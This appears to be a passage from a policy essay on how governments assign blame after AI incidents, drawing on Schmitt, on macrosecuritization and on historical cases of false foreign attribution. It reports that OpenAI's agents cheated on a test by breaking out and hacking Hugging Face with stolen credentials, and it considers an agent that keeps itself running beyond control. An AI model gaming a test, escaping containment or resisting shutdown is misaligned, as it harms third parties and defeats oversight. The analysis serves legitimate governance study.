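Much of the proposal depends on what an enemy is. The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave the most influential strict definition in *The Concept of the Political*, first published in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010) recounts that he sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents, and that scholars still argue over how far his earlier work leads to those positions. His definition is still useful because it separates enemies from other dangers more sharply than everyday speech does.

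For Schmitt an enemy exists only when "one fighting collectivity of people confronts a similar collectivity", at least potentially. The conflict is public, so a person one hates or a business competitor is not an enemy in this sense. The enemy needn't be evil, and trading with him can even be profitable. He is an enemy because the two groups might really kill each other over their way of life. Only the groups themselves, not a neutral outsider, can judge whether their conflict has become that serious.

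Schmitt thought an enemy nation could later become neutral or a friend. He contrasted this kind of enemy, whom one needs only to drive back behind his borders, with an opponent whom people portray as a monster and feel obliged to destroy. His translator, George Schwab, calls the first a "clean" enemy and the second a foe.

He also thought that humanity could not wage war, because it had no enemy, "at least not on this planet". He reasoned that an enemy is still a human being, so nobody can be the enemy of humanity as such. That argument doesn't cover a machine, or Reagan's aliens. His definition of an enemy excludes a machine because it requires a collectivity of people, but someone could fairly argue that he included that requirement only because he was writing in 1927. It is more informative to drop the requirement and see which of the definition's other features an AI system has.

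### Comparing an AI system with that enemy

An AI system most resembles a foreign adversary in its ability to fight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a system, found ways past the defences and kept going through tens of thousands of automated actions. Stopping them would have taken much the same skills as stopping a foreign intelligence service.

Their aims were quite different. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's account, in which the models were trying to cheat on a test and targeted Hugging Face only because the answers might be there. Schmitt's enemy threatens a group's way of life, whereas these agents would presumably have ignored the company if the answers had been elsewhere. An AI system with a lasting aim that conflicted with people's, such as keeping itself running whatever the consequences, would come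 closer to being an enemy in Schmitt's sense.

A hostile state also survives a lost battle, remembers it and may try again under a new government. An AI agent in a company's test has a purpose only during the test, which the company can end. This would change if copies of a model were running on machines its developer could not reach, because the developer could no longer switch it off from one place.

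The strangest part of comparing an AI system to an enemy army is working out who the enemy is. Schmitt remarked that soldiers normally know whom to fight because the other side wears a uniform. According to Klonick, after the break-in OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that offered it the same models for its own defence. A country would not hire the army that had just invaded it to guard its border, but this made some sense with an AI model, since one copy can attack a network while another protects it, and the copies have no loyalty to each other.

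Deterrence fails for a related reason. A threat deters an attacker only if the chance of punishment times the loss it would bring exceeds the gain from attacking. A government has territory, money and officials to lose. An agent that is only pursuing a test score can lose only that score, so the victim of its attack has nothing to threaten it with. Only the developer can lower the score, for example by giving a zero to any run that leaves the test environment. In Edwards and colleagues' blame game, such an attacker would never count as "vulnerable", so a government gains nothing by blaming it.

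Much more capable systems might have more to lose, but they would not necessarily be easier to deter. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade and argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks could neither contain nor manage it. If he is right, comparing AI to an enemy state would be least useful for the highly capable systems that people fear most.

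Making peace raises the same problem. A state's representative can sign a treaty that binds the state's army and the next government. A copy of an AI model could agree to stop, but its agreement would not bind the other copies or a newer version. Anyone who considered an uncontrolled AI system an enemy would have to treat it as Schmitt's monster, which can only be destroyed.

Schmitt worried that a state claiming to fight for humanity can treat its opponents as outlaws, and he adapted a saying of the French writer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. He also imagined pacifists so hostile to war that they went to war against non-pacifists. Something similar could happen over AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI compared frontier models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligent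 AI, according to Klonick. If some countries adopted such a ban and used force against a country that kept building, they would have a human enemy in Schmitt's full sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Schmitt that a political community, unlike a person under attack, doesn't fully exist before it has an enemy, because it partly creates itself by deciding whom it is against. If so, this favours Reagan, since declaring machines the enemy might help to create a united humanity that doesn't yet exist. Whether states have ever done anything like this is a historical question.

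### When states try to protect all of humanity

Officials usually securitize an issue to protect their own state. "Macrosecuritization" means doing so to protect something larger, up to all of humankind. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why it so often fails. A memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reprints the abstract of his dissertation.

Sears thought that competing descriptions of a danger lead to different policies. The atomic bomb can be described as a threat to humanity, so that all states must accept limits on it, or as a threat to the nation if a rival has it, so that the nation must have more bombs. No world authority can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide which description prevails. When they are rivals, they fear "the Other" more than the threat itself. He named three conditions that affect which description prevails: how stable the distribution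 of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each description are, and what leaders believe about the threat.

His three detailed cases are the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence since 2014. The atomic case shows how rivalry can defeat a plan that both sides claim to want. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous atomic activities, and offered to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

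Sears counted three cases in which the great powers agreed and five in which they did not. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a researcher at Cambridge, lists the successes as nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, and the failures as international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI. Belfield doubted that the biological weapons treaty was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also thought Sears had left out an obvious success, the limits on anti-ballistic missiles. With both changes, the tally goes from three successes in eight to three in nine. There are too few cases, and the count depends too much on who classifies them, to measure how much rivalry matters.

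Rivalry can't be the whole explanation either. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they agreed to treaties against biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. Both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little use for them. They cooperated where the weapon was worth little to them or the rule mostly bound others. On that reading, AI is a hard case because Washington and Beijing both value it so highly.

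Other scholars point to different causes. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. They look for the cause in how people think about time, since talk of extinction presents humanity's time as finite. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) attributes the nuclear powers' unwillingness to disarm partly to their need for a stable sense of who they are. A rival could help supply that sense, in which case losing the rival would weaken it as well as bring relief.

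Some scholars also question whether success would be welcome. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether the policy Sears proposed would safeguard humanity or globalize power, a concern close to Schmitt's. Sears shared some of this concern, asking in a passage Belfield quotes, "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends ordinary risk management instead, arguing that it supports more lasting and cooperative responses than identifying threats does.

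None of the successes among these cases involved a common enemy, which is the most useful fact about them for Reagan's proposal. The great powers agreed to limit a weapon or to take a consequence of its use seriously. The AI incident channel between the United States and China is similar, because neither government needs to think of AI as an enemy to find the channel useful. The channel didn't stop American officials from pointing to Chinese hackers in December.

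### The dispute over "rogue"

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", and headline writers soon said that its AI had gone rogue. A soldier or an official goes rogue by disobeying, so the word implies that the system had duties and broke them. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reported that many observers saw OpenAI's wording as an attempt to shift the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI.

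Klonick, a law professor, made the fullest case against the word. She described three explanations of the incident that circulated after the disclosure. Admirers said it had happened because the models were so good. People worried about human extinction agreed, and found it alarming. Security specialists said it had happened because OpenAI had carelessly lowered the models' safeguards for the test. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

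She thought OpenAI's account served the company because an apology that presents the model as almost unstoppable also advertises it. She did not claim that OpenAI had staged anything, but she was concerned about the remedy. Representative Ted Lieu promoted the AI Kill Switch Act by saying that powerful systems "can go rogue". A kill switch suits a machine that is too powerful, but it does less about a company that switches off its own safeguards without outside oversight. For that problem, she preferred mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to others and security standards for internal tests.

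Klonick is persuasive about the remedies but less so about the facts. OpenAI may well have been careless, but that doesn't explain how the agents then found an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials. A company can be responsible for harm even when its agents acted independently, as with the law on dangerous animals. In many common-law countries, the keeper of an escaped tiger is liable for the harm it does even if he took care, because everyone knows what tigers can do. The tiger's independence makes the keeper's duty stricter. On this reasoning, a company that says its model acted unpredictably has given a good argument for holding the company liable next time.

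Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, took much the same position. In a television interview on 17 October, he rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk (2026). He had been discussing Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent it from happening again.

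Clayton runs the intelligence agencies and had the lead here, but at least in public he used a regulator's language. He spoke of a "product", which has a manufacturer, and said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". An official who wanted to mobilize the country against AI would more naturally have talked about a threat. The remark created no legal duty, though.

### How people divide the blame

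The public's views seem to be close to Clayton's, since most Britons in YouGov's survey held the company mainly responsible for such break-ins. Experiments suggest that people can blame the machine as well. Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, even though they didn't believe the agents had minds. Participants also doubted that punishing a machine would deter anyone or give victims justice, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets that a court could seize.

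Blame also depends on who else was involved. In a 2020 study of car crashes in which a person and a computer shared control, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when only one made a mistake, people blamed that one, but when both did, people blamed the human driver more than the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish noticed a similar pattern in real accidents, including Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors over the design of the control room. She called the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a collision.

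These findings don't transfer easily to the 2026 incidents, in which nobody was at the controls when the harm happened. With no operator to blame, people may blame the developer more, as the British poll suggests. The experiments also involved cars and robots whose makers were not accusing them of disobedience. Nobody appears to have tested whether a company reduces its share of the blame by saying that its system went rogue. The experiment would be cheap, and companies have an incentive to make the claim anyway, because an AI system can't sue or contradict them.

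### One outage, three causes

Suppose a telephone network serving ten million people fails for three days. Ambulances arrive late and some patients die. The cause could be a foreign intelligence agency, an American company's AI agent during a test, or an AI agent that nobody has controlled for months and that runs on machines in several countries. The damage is the same in all three cases, and so is most of the evidence available on the first day.

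| | Foreign agency | Company's agent under test | Agent nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The agency | The company | Owners of the machines it runs on |
| Whom a government can punish | The state and its officers | The company, perhaps its managers | Whoever lost or released it, if known |
| Whom it can deter | That state and others like it | The company and its competitors | Future developers, but not the agent |
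| With whom it can bargain | The state | The company | Other governments and hosting companies |

The company is the easiest of the three to deal with. A telephone call may end the attack, and a court can order the company to pay. Deterring other companies is harder because the accident is unlikely in any one test. If isolating a test properly costs $5 million and removes a 2% chance of the outage, a company that cares only about money will do so only if it expects a penalty above $250 million. If it thinks investigators have an even chance of tracing the agent, the penalty must exceed $500 million. According to Klonick, the AI Kill Switch Act proposes penalties of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company would have to break the Act's rules for thirteen days to reach $250 million.

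A foreign agency is harder to reach but simpler to understand. The government can impose sanctions, threaten harsher measures and offer to stop some activity of its own in return. It may also do none of this, as Trump did in 2025 and 2026, if it wants other things from the agency's government.

If nobody controls an AI agent, the government has no one to threaten or bargain with. The agent's developer may have gone bankrupt, or may have published the model openly for anyone to copy. Stopping the agent means finding the machines it runs on, disconnecting them and repairing the flaw it used, which is more like controlling an epidemic than fighting a war. Of the cases with no foreign state to blame, this is therefore the one in which security agencies, which already trace foreign hackers, would have the strongest reason to take over.

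Rival governments would also have the most reason to cooperate, since some of the machines would be on their territory. But each would have to believe that the others had lost control of the agent or never had it. A hostile agency that was caught could claim its agent had escaped, and a state whose agent really had escaped could not easily prove it. One response is to apply Clayton's rule to states and hold each responsible for what runs from its territory, much as Biden told Moscow that it had some responsibility for the criminals behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. That would give the government somebody to bargain with whatever the cause, but it would sometimes punish a country whose only fault was failing to notice.

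## How officials supply an enemy when an event has none

A government that blames another country for a runaway agent can at least point to machines in that country. Officials sometimes link a foreign state to an event on much less evidence, and the last step of the argument about mobilization allows for this.

### Rival accounts of a crisis

*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) describes how officials and their critics promote competing accounts of a disaster in its aftermath. They all interpret the event in ways that help them escape blame, keep or gain support, and advance policies they already favoured.

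Officials disagree about how much an event matters, with some calling it bad luck that requires no change and others treating it as proof that the whole system has failed. They also disagree about its cause. The people in office are victims like everyone else if the cause was external, such as a foreign attack or a freak storm, but they may be culprits if it was internal, such as an agency that ignored warnings. Boin and colleagues compared 15 cases and found that leaders tended to come out of a crisis better when the public saw its cause as external, when the leaders hadn't been in office long, and when experts rather than politicians ran the main inquiry, though 15 cases are too few to separate these influences.

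This gives officials a motive that the polls on rallies don't measure. Naming a foreign state rarely makes a president much more popular, but it may keep him from losing support. The motive is strongest when the cause was domestic. After an AI accident, critics will ask why the government let a company run dangerous tests without inspection, and an official can avoid the question by changing the subject to China. An easier way to avoid it is to treat the event as minor. The White House came close to that in July 2026, when an official said only that it was monitoring OpenAI's disclosure.

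Which account people accept probably also depends on who holds the evidence in the first weeks and whether the public already expects trouble from the accused country. Both factors mattered when the battleship *Maine* blew up in 1898.

### The *Maine*, Oklahoma City and anthrax

The *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing about 260 of her crew. Spain ruled Cuba, where rebels had been fighting for independence since 1895. Within two days, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* reported that an enemy had blown up the ship. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, privately blamed "an act of dirty treachery on the part of the Spaniards". Philip Alger, the Navy's leading expert on explosives, thought a fire in a coal bunker had set off the ship's ammunition.

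In late March 1898, a naval court of inquiry decided that a mine had exploded under the hull of the USS *Maine*, but it didn't say who had laid it. The United States went to war with Spain in April. In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover published a study in which two engineers re-examined the evidence from the wreck and concluded that the most likely cause was an internal explosion, probably from a bunker fire. A 1998 computer study for *National Geographic* was less conclusive and didn't rule out a mine. Nobody has produced good evidence that the Spanish government sank the ship, and it had good reason to avoid a war it was likely to lose.

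The official accusation was weaker than the public one. Congress voted $50 million for defence on 9 March, almost three weeks before the court reported. In his April message to Congress, President McKinley argued that Spain couldn't keep a visiting ship safe in its own harbour, which would be true even if Madrid had known nothing about a mine. He didn't accuse the Spanish government of destroying the *Maine*. The war in Cuba also gave him a reason to intervene, and historians still argue about how much the ship's loss contributed to the decision.

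After the Oklahoma City bombing, suspicion of foreign attackers lasted only two days. A truck bomb destroyed a federal building there on 19 April 1995 and killed 168 people. Television commentators quickly suggested that Middle Eastern terrorists were responsible. The FBI then identified the bomber as Timothy McVeigh, an American army veteran who hated the federal government. A state trooper had already arrested him during a traffic stop.

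The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which Congress passed a year later, nevertheless included major provisions on foreign terrorism. It lets the secretary of state list foreign terrorist organizations and makes it a crime to give them material support. Madeleine Albright published the first list, of 30 groups, in October 1997. The United States has no equivalent list of American groups, partly because the Constitution protects citizens who join unpopular organizations.

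After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress passed measures against foreign terrorist groups without anyone having to pretend that foreigners were responsible. President Clinton had sent Congress a counterterrorism bill with foreign groups in mind in February 1995, two months before the bombing. Afterwards, gun owners and civil libertarians resisted proposals for wider surveillance at home, and Congress dropped several of them, but foreign terrorist groups had no such defenders. An AI accident could similarly help pass a ban on Chinese models, even if everybody knew that an American model had caused it.

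The anthrax letters of 2001 are the closest precedent for a long period of uncertainty. In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Senator John McCain said on a talk show that some of the anthrax might have come from Iraq. In late October, after McCain's remark, ABC News cited unnamed sources in reporting that the spores contained bentonite, an additive it associated with Iraq's weapons programme. The White House denied the story, and scientists later found no bentonite. In November the FBI published a profile of the sender as a loner, probably living in the United States.

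Before the government knew who had sent the anthrax letters, federal funding for civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, and in 2004 Congress provided $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines. When Secretary of State Colin Powell argued at the United Nations in February 2003 that Iraq was hiding anthrax, he reminded his audience of the letters, though he didn't say that Iraq had sent them.

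In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury tested the case. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

Preparing for anthrax made sense no matter who had mailed the letters, and after September 11 Congress would probably have paid for it without the reports about Iraq. The foreign explanation mattered more to the choice of precautions. Congress tightened background checks on laboratory staff, but the new money also paid for more laboratories and more people handling dangerous germs. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, this spending increased the number of people able to carry out a similar attack.

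No president in the three cases stated as fact that a foreign government was responsible. Newspapers, commentators, a senator and anonymous sources raised the suspicion, and the government acted while people still held it or, after Oklahoma City, after they had dropped it. Suspicion of a foreign enemy can therefore influence a response without a formal accusation or a lie from the president.

### Pointing abroad in 2026

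No senior American official is known to have blamed a foreign state for the Hugging Face break-in. But officials linked foreign states to the dangers of AI in several other ways, and some of their statements are better supported than others.

The Super Intelligence Force's first case involved an American company's runaway agents. On 16 October, the day after the force first met, Jay Clayton told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical ability. "We need to stay ahead of them," he said. Frudd, who reported the interview for the *Epoch Times*, explains Clayton's reasoning that public utilities and national defence both depend on digital infrastructure, and that AI increases risks that were already there. On this reasoning, rivals will exploit any weakness, whoever created it.

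There is good evidence for this claim. In September Anthropic reported that the Iranian government had used Claude to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East, and that a Chinese-linked operation had used it to try to recruit Uyghurs in the Syrian army as spies. But staying ahead would not have prevented either, because both relied on a leading American model. It would be better for the company to monitor its customers more closely, which the government could require by regulation.

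Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the related argument that slowing down would hand rivals the lead. In June he ranked China getting ahead above other AI risks, Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He went further on 8 September, saying, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The remark seemed to be aimed at Americans who objected to data centres near their homes. President Trump had warned in late August that their opposition could give China the upper hand.

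Nobody can check a prediction like Bessent's in advance. It also assumes that a safety rule would make the United States lose its lead, but that depends on the rule. A duty to report break-ins delays a company far less than a limit on training. The argument uses the adversary as a reason to do less about a domestic company, so it works against regulation and does not necessarily lead to a security mobilization. Trump used the adversary this way in September. He agreed with Xi Jinping on a system for warning each other of AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

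Bessent also described the tools themselves as foreign. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, he told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'* explains that he meant distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that he threatened sanctions the next day. He gave no examples of the watermarks.

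On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from American models since at least late 2024. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying only that the companies had potentially acted with its awareness.

In November Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack people were seeing came from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. Taken literally, this is false, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and at least one Artex user relied on Claude. He may have meant the FBI's narrower finding about Artex, which evidence supports.

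His two complaints about Chinese models, that they copy American ones and that they are dangerous, are also in some tension. If Chinese developers copied American models' abilities, part of the danger began in American laboratories. Both complaints can still be true, because a copy may have the original's skills without its safeguards.

Clayton used the arrest of an insider in a similar way. On 13 October prosecutors announced charges against a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government. Clayton said that day that the incident showed why winning the AI race was a matter of national security. On CNBC he said it showed "the lengths that people will go to try and supplant our leadership", but he didn't say that any state had sponsored it.

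The charges are allegations, and they are only loosely connected to a race between nations. Saudi Arabia is an American partner and is not on the list of foreign adversaries, and a thief might want to sell secrets to a local competitor. Winning the race wouldn't protect a conference room either, since the company with the best technology has the most worth stealing. The arrest does support a more modest point Clayton made in the same interview, that companies should be wary of both commercial and state espionage.

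### When the company is the threat

In early 2026 the administration treated an American company as a danger to national security. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop those as well.

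The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces statements by Trump and Hegseth. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

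Neither man accused Anthropic of working for a foreign state. The department came closest to describing an enemy in a memo of 2 March, in which Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, warned of relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael counted the company's conduct in the press as part of the risk. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) notes that no American company had ever publicly received this designation, which Congress intended to protect military systems from enemy sabotage.

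Hegseth made formal designations under two laws on 3 March, and the difference in their wording mattered a great deal in court.

| Measure | What it required | At whom the wording is aimed | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Anthropic | Unlawful, California district court, August |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Anthropic | Unlawful, same ruling |
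| Designation under the defence supply-chain statute, 3 March | No Anthropic products in national-security systems | "An adversary" | Unlawful, same ruling |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain act, 3 March | Anthropic's products leave the department's systems and contractors' work for it | "Any person" | Upheld by a Washington appeals court, September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Commerce Department directive, 12 June | No foreign national may use two Anthropic models | Foreigners of any nationality | No known ruling; lasted two weeks |

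In California, Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. She also found that the company didn't fit the statute's definition of a risk from an adversary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. It conceded that the models were no riskier than any other opaque AI model and relied on a lack of trust.

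The government's behaviour weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." By April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

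The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the 2018 act. The act covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Two of the three judges thought "manipulate" required no bad motive, so they found it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the California court could reasonably find no hostile intent, because the statute it applied used narrower language.

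The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. The appeals court found that the failed contract negotiation, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had caused the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that this contradicts the California court's finding of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

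Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched a law meant for threats such as foreign sabotage to cover an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would apply to a logistics firm that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

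The government's position doesn't depend on calling Anthropic an enemy, though. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute's statement on the California ruling, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology puts operations at risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander whose equipment fails to carry out an order has the same problem whatever the manufacturer's reasons. That is a sound argument for choosing another supplier, which nobody disputed the department could do. It gives much less support to Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work.

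A foreign enemy still helped the government, but as background. War with Iran began within days of the dispute. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed one company's financial loss against having judges interfere with military technology "during an active military conflict".

This dispute began with a contract rather than a harmful event, so it is weak evidence of what officials would do after an accident. It does show that they have a legal power they could use then. If the Washington ruling stands, a secretary can exclude an American company on security grounds without alleging that it is an adversary or serves one. But he could not use the 2018 act to stop the company from training models or running dangerous tests, and excluding a supplier is much less than a security mobilization.

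The June directive on Anthropic's models shows how a government can fit a domestic problem into a law about foreigners. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic as saying the order required the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. The stated problem was a way around Fable's safeguards. An American criminal could have used it as easily as a Chinese spy, yet the order covered only foreigners. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone in response, so the order worked like a general recall.

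The choice of law cut off even allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the move "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. A recall power that didn't mention nationality would have suited the problem better, but Congress had not passed one.

A national security memorandum that Trump signed a week earlier grouped companies with enemies even more closely. It tells the security agencies to make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system their staff depend on. That is a reasonable requirement for a weapon, and it equates the two only in their potential to disable the system.

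### Whom the Justice Department is looking for

The Justice Department gave its prosecutors a wider list of suspects. Its Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, is based on a memo of 13 October. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the memo lists three groups that might misuse AI: foreign states and those they sponsor, international criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct".

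Foreign states come first on the task force's list, and the department justifies the task force by the need to safeguard American leadership in AI. But the list also includes domestic companies, which is evidence that officials can organize against AI dangers without blaming only foreigners. Prosecutors may still find the foreign and criminal suspects easier to charge, because computer-crime law mostly deals with people who break in knowingly. A company whose AI agents escaped from a test might have broken no criminal law.

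The task force will coordinate investigations, set priorities and write guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI. Its members come from several parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. It absorbed a group the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws, and it will advise on legislation that supports innovation "without burdensome regulation". It is therefore responsible for both pursuing companies that misuse AI and keeping the rules on them light. Bracewell doesn't report any new money or legal powers for it.

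### Accounts with no foreign state

When officials blame a foreign adversary, other people offer several different explanations of the same events. Security specialists and many lawyers prefer to blame negligence, which leads to lawsuits, inspections and fines. Critics of the government also use that explanation to ask who should have been supervising the company.

Treating the event as an accident leads to less punishment and more engineering. American aviation works partly on this principle. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find their causes, and the law bars lawyers from using its official reports in damages suits, which helps to separate learning from blame. AI companies have an interest in calling an event an accident, since "nobody could have foreseen it" is also a legal defence. That defence becomes less convincing after repeated escapes from tests.

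Economists would be more likely to describe a market failure. A company that takes a month to properly isolate its tests pays the whole cost of the delay, while much of the harm from an escape falls on strangers. Its competitors also gain from the delay. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone. This account points to common rules. It has no villain, which may be why politicians rarely use it. It can also describe the competition between the United States and China, since each government fears that the other will benefit from its restraint. Seen this way, the rival is a possible partner in an agreement.

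A country's role in an incident may not match its reputation. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse an attack by American models. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the American services that had refused to help. David Sacks's proposal to reduce limits on American models would also have solved this problem.

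### When pointing abroad is right

Sherman also thinks the Chinese threat is serious, particularly because Beijing is using AI agents in cyberattacks. An official can have good reasons to talk about a rival after an accident in which the rival played no part. Suppose a test at an American company exposes a flaw that will probably cause one more $50 million accident a year. If there is also a 10% chance each year that a hostile state will use the flaw to do $2 billion of damage, the expected annual loss from the hostile state is $200 million, four times as much. A security official should then spend most of his time on the hostile state, although it has done nothing yet.

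The same figures also show that he should ask for the flaw to be repaired. That would remove both risks, so the foreign danger strengthens the case for a repair. It would be a mistake to use the larger figure as a reason to leave the company alone.

One way to judge an official's statement is to remove the foreign state from it and see whether the proposed measure still follows. Hardening public networks still makes sense, since it helps against spies, gangs and runaway agents. Sanctions on companies that copy American models no longer follow, but that is legitimate, because foreign conduct is the whole reason for them. Clayton's inference from a hidden recorder to winning a global race doesn't follow even with the foreign state included.

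### When the foreign account fails

Technical evidence can defeat a false accusation if it arrives quickly. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. The Spanish government blamed ETA, a Basque separatist group it had long fought. An attack by Islamists would have drawn attention to the government's unpopular support for the Iraq war. Police soon found evidence that pointed to Islamists, and many voters concluded that the government was hiding it. The governing party, which had been ahead in the polls, lost. Rickover's study of the *Maine* might have helped to prevent the Spanish-American War, but it appeared 78 years later.

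AI break-ins leave detailed logs, but the logs don't always show who was responsible, as Hugging Face found. A false accusation against a foreign state could therefore go unrefuted for weeks if the only evidence came from the victim.

A confession ends the uncertainty much more reliably. After OpenAI admitted what its agents had done, an official who blamed China for that break-in would have looked foolish. But companies may confess less often if they expect the government to treat them as security threats. Michael, who described Anthropic as a hostile party in March, has since October run the system through which AI companies are to report their own breaches. A company that fears losing government contracts has a reason to report late or say as little as possible, and in the meantime suspicion can fall on a foreign state.

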